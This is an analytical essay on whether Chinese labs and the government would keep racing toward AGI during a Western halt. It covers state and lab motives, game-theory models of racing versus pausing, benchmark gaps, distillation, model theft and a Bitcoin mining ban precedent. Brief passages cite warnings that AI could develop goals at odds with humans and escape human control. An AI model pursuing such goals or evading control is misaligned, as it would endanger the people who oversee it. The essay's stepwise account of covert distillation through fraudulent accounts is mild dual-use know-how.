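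Beijing may still want transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. AI Plus would produce roughly that if it succeeded beyond anyone's hopes. But officials are trying to get there by using AI everywhere, and they have shown much less interest in paying for the most capable model in the world. They could continue AI Plus for years with existing models.

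### What the laboratories want

The founders of Chinese AI companies are more ambitious. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang called AGI the company's "main quest" and said that nearly all its resources would go into finding the limits of machine intelligence. He had so little interest in consumers that the company once considered closing its chatbot. The South China Morning Post reports that he also put around 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) of his own money into DeepSeek's recent funding round, almost half the total.

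Other Chinese companies now talk the way DeepSeek does, though it once looked like an exception. Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other companies discuss recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, in their earnings presentations. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that the lead developer of Xiaomi's models told policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

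Some of this is salesmanship. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, explained his theory of AGI in an interview just before the company went public. But Qian also warns against concluding too much when a developer doesn't talk about such goals. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called its work recursive self-improvement, though an American lab probably would have.

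They may also differ in what they expect AGI to be. Many senior Chinese scientists believe that human-level intelligence requires a body and that a machine has to act in the physical world and learn from the results. On that theory, progress depends on robots and factories, which China has plenty of, and will take longer than under the American plan of having software write better software. Qian notes that this theory is convenient for a country with few advanced chips, though the American theory is equally convenient for a country with many. Not all Chinese researchers agree that intelligence requires a body. Liang considers models of the physical world irrelevant to higher intelligence and expects self-improving AI to solve robotics afterwards.

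China's leaders are hearing from these scientists. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. State-backed laboratories also present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of AI Plus is about applications.

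### What they spend

Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will each spend on average about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend in a year. Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba intends to spend in three years. DeepSeek's funding round came to between $6 billion and $7 billion, about an eighth of what OpenAI has committed to compute for this year.

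The ninefold gap in capital spending is a poor measure of how willing Chinese companies are, because export rules limit the chips they can buy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia-class hardware that Chinese companies use through partners abroad. The rent doesn't appear in Chinese capital spending. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Companies that rent abroad, and in some cases break export rules, evidently want more compute than they can get.

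The state could pay for a frontier project if it decided to. Chan mentions a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion, nearly three times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, but the government wants it to support robotics and other industries rather than one enormous training run. Fortune (2026) reports that Beijing's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in DeepSeek, so the state is knowingly funding a company that says it is pursuing AGI. But Liang himself contributed the most to the round, and he told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company fails.

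Hardly anyone else could afford to take part. The Emirates could, but they would be spending the money on chips that need Washington's permission.

### Which risks they accept

Here too the government looks more cautious than the laboratories. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative publication. jacquesthibs adds that the article doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers were already preparing for some of these dangers.

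China usually lets a new industry grow and steps in quickly once something goes wrong. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's collection that the new plan's term for this is "trigger-based regulation". It worked reasonably well for internet companies, because the state could correct their mistakes afterwards, but it would work badly for an AI that escaped control, because by then it might be too late to step in. So Beijing may fear losing control of an AI and still tolerate the research that leads to it, because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

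Liang never brought up the dangers of AGI in four hours with his investors. Chorzempa says Chinese labs expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to use their solutions. To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that's right, they think of AGI as a very good employee and so see little reason to fear it.

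Chinese laboratories are racing to build transformative AI as fast as their chips allow. The Chinese government is racing to make chips and spread AI through the economy, and its language resembles the American government's. Washington wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Beijing wants to "storm heavily fortified positions". But Beijing has not made AGI the purpose of a national project, and without such a project no Chinese laboratory could assemble the compute it would need to race without American models to copy.

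### The advantages of coming second

Chorzempa describes Chinese labs as "fast followers". A fast follower waits for others to find out what works, then does the same thing a few months later for less money.

Followers can save a great deal of money by learning from the leader's research. Final training runs took less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so a follower who knew everything OpenAI had learned from its experiments could have trained the same models for about a tenth of the cost. No follower learns that much, and Chan stresses that distillation only helps up to a point. But a follower does know that a method works before paying for it, and can also see the consequences of the leader's accidents.

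A follower's main disadvantage is that it can't charge as much as the leader. Chinese companies have mostly accepted this and release their models for anyone to download. Liang expects America to keep its lead in capability for now while China supplies cheap AI to the world, as it did with many manufactured goods.

Beijing may be reconsidering how freely it shares its AI models. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, writes that regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, just as Xi was promising to promote open-source AI abroad. But Chinese lab leaders told the Asia Society's delegation that they had felt no pressure to close their models. If regulators do impose limits, that would suggest officials have begun to treat the best models as strategic assets, which would be better evidence of a race than anything in the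 Five-Year Plan.

### What a follower does when the leader stops

American laboratories have never stopped frontier development, so nobody has seen how Chinese laboratories would react. A halt would make further progress more expensive for Chinese laboratories, because they would have to fund their own exploratory research, but it would also increase the reward, because they could take the lead.

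Suppose copying an advance costs $1 billion and discovering one costs $5 billion. A company that spends $5 billion a year can make five advances a year while it has a leader to copy, but only one after the leader stops. To keep its old pace, it would need $25 billion a year. Whether anyone would pay that depends on how much they want to be first, and fast followers have so far been willing to come second.

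A follower might therefore slow down. Engineers like Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who feel bound to keep up with everyone else, would feel less pressure. Investors who backed a company that imitates others cheaply may not want to fund expensive pioneering work. The Chinese government could get much of what it wants from AI Plus without new frontier models. A halt might even persuade the government that the danger was real, since the Americans would be giving up an enormous amount of money.

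The same sacrifice could also convince Beijing that AGI is worth far more than it had thought. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Qian quotes, is glad that China's leaders don't yet believe in AGI as Silicon Valley does, and worries about what they might do if they came to believe in it late. They can move quickly once they decide that an industry is strategic, and their new plan already includes studying very large computing clusters. Liang already wants to reach AGI, whether or not the Americans are ahead, but he might not get far on his own. Huawei has allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips, fewer than it sold to larger Chinese internet companies, while a serious attempt to take the lead would require the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s.

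China might negotiate, offering to limit its own AI development in exchange for something it wants, such as chips. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. An American halt would help such talks by showing that Washington was serious, but it would also give away the main thing Washington had to offer before any deal was made.

China could do more than one of these. The government might negotiate while DeepSeek kept developing models, or slow its own spending and let private companies try for the lead. The most likely response to a halt of a few months is probably that Chinese laboratories would carry on as before, since they would still have recent American models to learn from and no time to plan anything else.

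### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who expect China to continue developing frontier AI often say that it and the United States are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance even though both would prefer that neither did. If the AI race works this way, China would advance whether or not the West restricted development.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models a race between two equal countries that each choose careful or accelerated development of AGI. The first to reach AGI gets an outcome worth A, and the other gets one worth B. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers the value of the outcome by c for both. If only one accelerates, the careful country arrives first with probability x, which is below ½.

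Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be ¼. If both are careful, each can expect 6. If one accelerates, it can expect 8 − c and the careful one 4 − c. If both accelerate, each gets 6 − c. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore pays only if c is below 2, or in general if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c.

When this is true, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is higher, it becomes a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Both sides can take care, once they trust each other, or both can accelerate.

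If its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because 6 − c is more than 4 − c however large c is. This follows from the strong assumption that both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as either accelerates. Under that assumption, holding back alone removes none of the danger, which determines the model's answer on whether a country should do it.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, and g the amount by which careful development earns more per round than accelerating against a careful rival. Mutual care is then stable if

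((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < g.

With c = 1 in the example above, the square bracket equals 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, g must exceed 1, but if the chance is one in ten, a g of 0.11 is enough. A government that thinks AGI is distant and cares mostly about useful applications is therefore easier to keep to an agreement, and Beijing's official outlook fits this description well. But if accelerating yields more in the meantime, g is negative, and a long wait makes cooperation harder.

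Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to superintelligence. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if this is true, a race invites war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. States that care about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint, and the only obstacle is a lack of trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND study, also finds that cumulative risks could make cooperation possible.

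### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival races. The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Two of the researchers hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, so they may be inclined to favor this conclusion.

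In their model, a leader and a follower each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a state that paused wins, there is none. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. Catastrophe costs both sides C. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

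P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ the uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Write B for 0.15/σ and q for the rival's chance of winning if both choose alike. A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B)) q − 1

and should pause even against a rival that races if

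C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1) q − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

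When one side has a lead, the two sides should pause at different values of C. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. The leader should then pause on its own once C reaches 1.0, but the follower should join only above 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chances from 10% to 33%. Between those two values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is the outcome that people who raise the objection about China expect. Negotiation matters most when the two sides are nearly equal.

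The next table shows how much the thresholds for equal states move when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | C at which a mutual pause holds | C at which a state pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing safely is less bad (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| A state that pauses alone can't win | 2.3 | no value is high enough |

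The last row matters most. In the model, a state can pause and still win. An equal state that pauses alone keeps an 18% chance of winning, and the leader in the nine-out-of-ten example keeps 67%. This is reasonable for careful pacing but not for a halt. If a halted state can't win, its rival is certain to win and the risk of catastrophe is 15% with or without the halt, so halting alone gives up the chance to win without making anyone safer. The case for mutual restraint still holds under this change, because C only has to exceed 2.3.

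A supporter of a halt can answer that the model leaves out time. Each side chooses only once, so a halt in the model can't delay superintelligence or give safety researchers more time, a limitation that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. The case for one country halting alone then depends on the delay it causes or on persuading the other country to join.

The value given to W also needs justification. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away amounts to setting W = 1. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to race.

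The model also assumes that both governments see the same risk. Roussel and colleagues base their claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI mainly on open letters, American opinion polls and Western policies, such as Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which expresses concern about catastrophic risks and which China signed. The *Qiushi* article, which appeared six months after their paper, is more useful evidence about Beijing, though it is only one article.

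Finally, each country in the model is a single player, but Liang and Xi may disagree about C. If the Chinese government feared superintelligence, it could stop DeepSeek, much as it stopped the sale of Manus. If it merely had other priorities, it would probably let Liang continue with his own money and whatever chips he could find.

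## How far behind Chinese models are and how much they depend on American work

DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals intend to keep building better models. Premise 5 concerns whether they could do so during a Western halt, without a Western frontier to copy. That depends on how close they are to the frontier now and how much of their progress they owe to American work.

### How many months?

The longest record of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. American companies made every model that has led the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

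The gap varies so much partly because major models are released months apart, so China looks closer just after a big Chinese release than just before one. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, slightly above what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, which put China four months behind. The models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about the same. American models had passed that level in April, so by December the gap had doubled to eight months.

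CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. It used a method from school examinations, where the examiner has to work out how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of marks. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

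p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated each model's score from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's results on individual benchmarks show where much of the difference comes from:

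| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| CAISI's private programming test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

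The American lead is seven points on one programming test and 34 on another, which nobody outside CAISI had seen. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score. As an American government office, CAISI might like to find a large American lead, but it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report.

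Several estimates of a shorter lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but this isn't quite a comparison of China with America, because Alibaba, for one, keeps its best models closed. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

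Mozilla based its figure on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this length doubles about every four months in software engineering. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks slightly more than twice as long as the best open model can.

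The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, on 70 narrow hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's overall range for the two newer models as four to seven months. V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, five on those AISI chose and eight on those CAISI chose.

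### Percentages and the autumn of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, put the gap between Chinese and US AI at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

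A percentage gap between index scores means little unless one knows where the scale begins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, when the best Chinese models scored about 145.3, or 5.6% less. If Epoch AI had numbered its scale 100 points lower, the same gap would be 16%. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress at that rate.

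The gap Bloomberg measures narrowed in June after GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs on its own over many steps. Tests with a lot of coding probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Because a computer can check whether a program works, coding is the easiest skill to practise by trial and error. It is also the easiest to copy, since a laboratory can throw away the copied answers that fail. A model could be excellent at coding and still be poor at deciding which research is worth doing. But coding is a large part of AI research, so these rankings still matter to anyone worried about a follower automating its research.

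The most recent figures look much worse for China. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, changed its index on 27 October. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from December, explains that questions whose text or answers are private now carry 60% of the weight instead of 45%, and four long agent tasks carry 55%. The best Chinese model was four points behind on the old index in January, 12 behind when the new index appeared, and 18 behind by early December, when MiniMax-M4 scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

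The new tests may explain much of the change from four points to 12, but not the change from 12 to 18. The tests stayed the same during that second change, while the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. On the index's test of autonomous research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had just brought Bloomberg's gap down to 3%, scored 13%.

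A few weeks with several American releases don't establish a trend, for the same reason that July 2025 didn't. Still, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months in late November, and some people in China had expected something like this. In April, Epoch AI's newsletter quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening, even though he had commercial reasons to say the opposite.

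### Models that nobody can buy

Nearly all these comparisons use released models, and American companies sometimes have much better ones in-house. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a week or two before releasing it. The comment's estimate of the true gap is about six months.

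That is an outsider's guess from one pair of models. The adjustment is surely in the right direction, though, and may be growing, because Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April only to selected partners. Chinese laboratories also can't learn from an unreleased model unless somebody leaks or steals it.

### Looking back and looking forward

Estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind measure the raw lead, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In a halt, the catch-up time matters more, which is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. If V4 Pro was eight months behind and DeepSeek could advance only half as fast as OpenAI had once it was on its own, DeepSeek would need 16 months to reach the level at which OpenAI stopped.

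Epoch AI's figures for open models have a version of this problem. The average gap since January is four months when measured in time and 8 points when measured in capability. At the frontier's usual speed of 14 points a year, a follower would need seven months to gain 8 points. The gap in time is shorter presumably because the leaders gained their latest 8 points unusually quickly.

Followers can also advance faster than leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a frontier laboratory jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done. With each new era, the time open models took to match the closed model that started it has halved.

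If that trend continued, a follower might catch up with a halted leader in less time than the raw lead suggests. But followers caught up this quickly while the leaders' models were on sale and could be studied and copied, and an American company had opened each era. We therefore can't use the trend to estimate how long a Chinese laboratory would need to open the fourth era.

### Home-grown and American sources

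China's domestic sources of AI capability are locally educated researchers, Chinese chips and plenty of data. Chinese laboratories have also invented methods that others now use, including DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute.

Chinese laboratories draw on American work through imported chips, published methods, distillation, stolen secrets, people who return from American laboratories, and American models that their engineers use as tools. Smuggled chips alone make up about a third of China's compute. A Huxiu article calls Nvidia's chips and distillation the "two legs" on which Chinese laboratories have survived for the past two years, and says that both are now being blocked. The admission is more convincing because the article is patriotic and ends by predicting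 a golden age for Chinese AI.

Published methods are hard to separate from a laboratory's own work, because using them takes skill. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, but it had to do real research because OpenAI had kept most of the details secret. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first runner did. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. American companies copy Chinese ideas too, and can do so more easily because Chinese laboratories publish more.

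The use of American models in research is the newest and least documented channel. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, alleges that Chinese laboratories use American models to accelerate their own AI research. They very probably do, since American researchers now rely heavily on the same models, but nobody has published an estimate of how much time this saves the Chinese laboratories.

### How distillation works

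In the strict sense, distillation means training a small "student" model on the full list of probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next word. An outsider who buys access to Claude or ChatGPT usually sees only the finished text. What people accuse Chinese laboratories of is therefore cruder, and goes roughly like this:

1. The laboratory opens accounts with the American company. If the company doesn't serve China, this requires false identities or a middleman.
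2. Its engineers write a large number of prompts in the areas where they want to improve, such as fixing software or using a web browser.
3. The teacher answers them, and the engineers store the answers, including any intermediate steps they can see.
4. They discard bad answers. For code and mathematics, a program can do this by running the code or checking the result.
5. They train their own model to produce the remaining answers word by word. This model has already learned language and general knowledge from a much larger body of text.
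6. They usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and learns from its own successes and failures.

The fifth step needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all (a token is a word or part of one).

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. It says Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so, and MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggests a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and Congress and the White House have taken up the issue.

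These companies all have an interest in the matter, since they lose business to cheap Chinese models. Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage" but also asks Congress to clarify that distillation is illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine, arguing that the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

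Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building one's own data pipeline. Outsiders have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

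### How much of the gap it closes

The best public evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek's smaller models, which were trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A student with nearly as many active parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest student, with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill to almost any model, but broad knowledge requires a fairly large student, which takes chips to train.

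From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach a given broad level of capability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. How many months this saves depends on how quickly frontier training advances. Training budgets have grown about fourfold a year, and algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, if one accepts the estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over that period. Together, these increase the effective compute used in frontier training about tenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold saving equals just under six months of progress, so a seven-month gap would have been about thirteen months without distillation.

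Sceptics reply that distillation explains much less than this. They have several good arguments:

- MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be a waste if they could get most of what they need from Claude's answers.
- Reasoning and agent skills come largely from the sixth step above, and a laboratory has to build the practice environments and pay for the reinforcement learning itself.
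- A student that only imitates shouldn't overtake its teachers, yet GLM-5.2 briefly led a ranking in agentic coding.
- Distilled models often do well on the benchmarks they prepared for and worse elsewhere, so test scores exaggerate what the student has learned.

The last argument also implies that Chinese models are further behind than their scores suggest. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may be an example. scaling01 notes that it appeared to have caught up with American models released in the preceding weeks on the benchmarks that Moonshot chose. CAISI and AISI then tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the result and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. American companies train their models to refuse many requests for such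 attacks, so there would be fewer answers to copy. However, ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, and a model with little training in hacking would also score poorly.

Without distillation, China would probably be some months further behind but would still have good laboratories. Anthropic forecasts that the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped both distillation and the flow of foreign chips. If the lead was seven months in mid-2026 and took two years to grow that much, Chinese laboratories would still have made between 7 and 19 months' worth of American progress in that time, or roughly 30% to 80% of the American pace. So even a company that wants both channels closed, and has reason to stress how much they matter, expects Chinese progress to continue without them. But Anthropic's forecast also assumes that American laboratories keep advancing and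 putting out new products and papers that Chinese laboratories can learn from, which they would not do under a halt.

### Theft and security

A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. Someone who steals them gets the model without paying for the experiments or the training run, and needs chips only to use it or train it further. The thief would still not know how the developers chose the data or which approaches had failed, and so could run the model long before being able to build its successor.

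Secrets about methods are easier to steal than weights because they take up less space and many employees know them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he had ties to Chinese start-ups. China would need this knowledge of how to build and run clusters as much during a halt as it does now.

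Laboratories find it hard to secure their models because thousands of staff, and increasingly AI agents with access to internal systems, work with them every day. A halt on development would make an unreleased model easier to protect, because the company could disconnect it and lock it away. But the halt would also make the model more worth stealing, since it would remain the best in the world for some time.

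### What a halt would do to each source

| Source of Chinese capability | When the halt begins | Once a Chinese laboratory has drawn level |
|---|---|---|
| New American methods and products | Stop appearing | Still none |
| Distillation | Continues while American companies sell access | Little left to learn |
| American models as research tools | Remain useful | Chinese models do the job as well |
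| Stolen weights and secrets | Very valuable, above all for unreleased models | Little left to steal |
| Staff returning from America | Bring current knowledge | Bring old knowledge |
| Imported chips | Depend on export controls | Just as useful as before |
| Chinese chips, researchers and data | Continue to improve | Continue to improve |

Only the first source would stop immediately, and Chinese laboratories might hardly notice for some months while they worked through what the Americans had already shown to be possible.

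Distillation would last longer and might become easier. American companies would have spare chips and a greater need for revenue, so they would have little reason to turn customers away. A Chinese lab could keep collecting answers from the same frozen model until its own model was equally good. A government that wanted a halt to delay everyone could shorten this period by requiring companies to check who their customers are.

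A Chinese laboratory could therefore get a good deal of American help in reaching the level where Western frontier development had stopped, but it would lose most of that help once it got there. After that, it would rely on its own people, its own data, and whatever chips China could make or import.

The rules for finished but unreleased American models would matter too. If Anthropic or OpenAI could sell these models during the halt, the best models available for others to copy would keep improving for a while after research had stopped, giving Chinese laboratories several more months of new material to learn from.

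## What happened when one country restricted a technology and others did not

Western laboratories have never halted frontier development, so evidence on how other countries would respond has to come from government restrictions on other technologies. Four cases each test a different part of the objection. China's ban on Bitcoin mining tests whether hardware moves abroad. American limits on funding for embryonic stem-cell research test whether scientists and money move, and European rules on genetically modified crops test whether companies do. The editing of human embryos tests whether anyone elsewhere wants to do the restricted work.

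### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins and fees. Miners call the number of guesses per second the hashrate. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a ban on mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

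The world's Bitcoin hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). That was roughly China's share at the time, so Chinese miners must have switched off at almost the same time. The hashrate rose by 20% in July and August, to about a quarter below its old level. It had almost fully recovered by late December and set a record in February 2022 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). If the recovery was steady, the world lost about five weeks of mining at the old rate. The true loss was probably somewhat larger, because the network might have grown during those six months without the ban.

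The table shows where bitcoin mining moved. The earliest figures come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), which used data from companies that coordinated about 37% of the network. The 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which the mining company Luxor published.

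| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | no figure | 6.8% | 11.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Mining recovered so fast because of how Bitcoin pays. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, explain that the total reward doesn't depend on how many machines compete for it. A miner who supplies hashrate h out of a world total H can expect to receive

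(h/H) × R

where R is the total reward. When 38% of H disappeared, each remaining miner's expected income in bitcoin rose by about 61%, once the network had adjusted the difficulty of its puzzle. That drew in more machines until the extra profit was gone. The price of bitcoin also roughly doubled between July and November 2021, which would have attracted miners with or without a ban.

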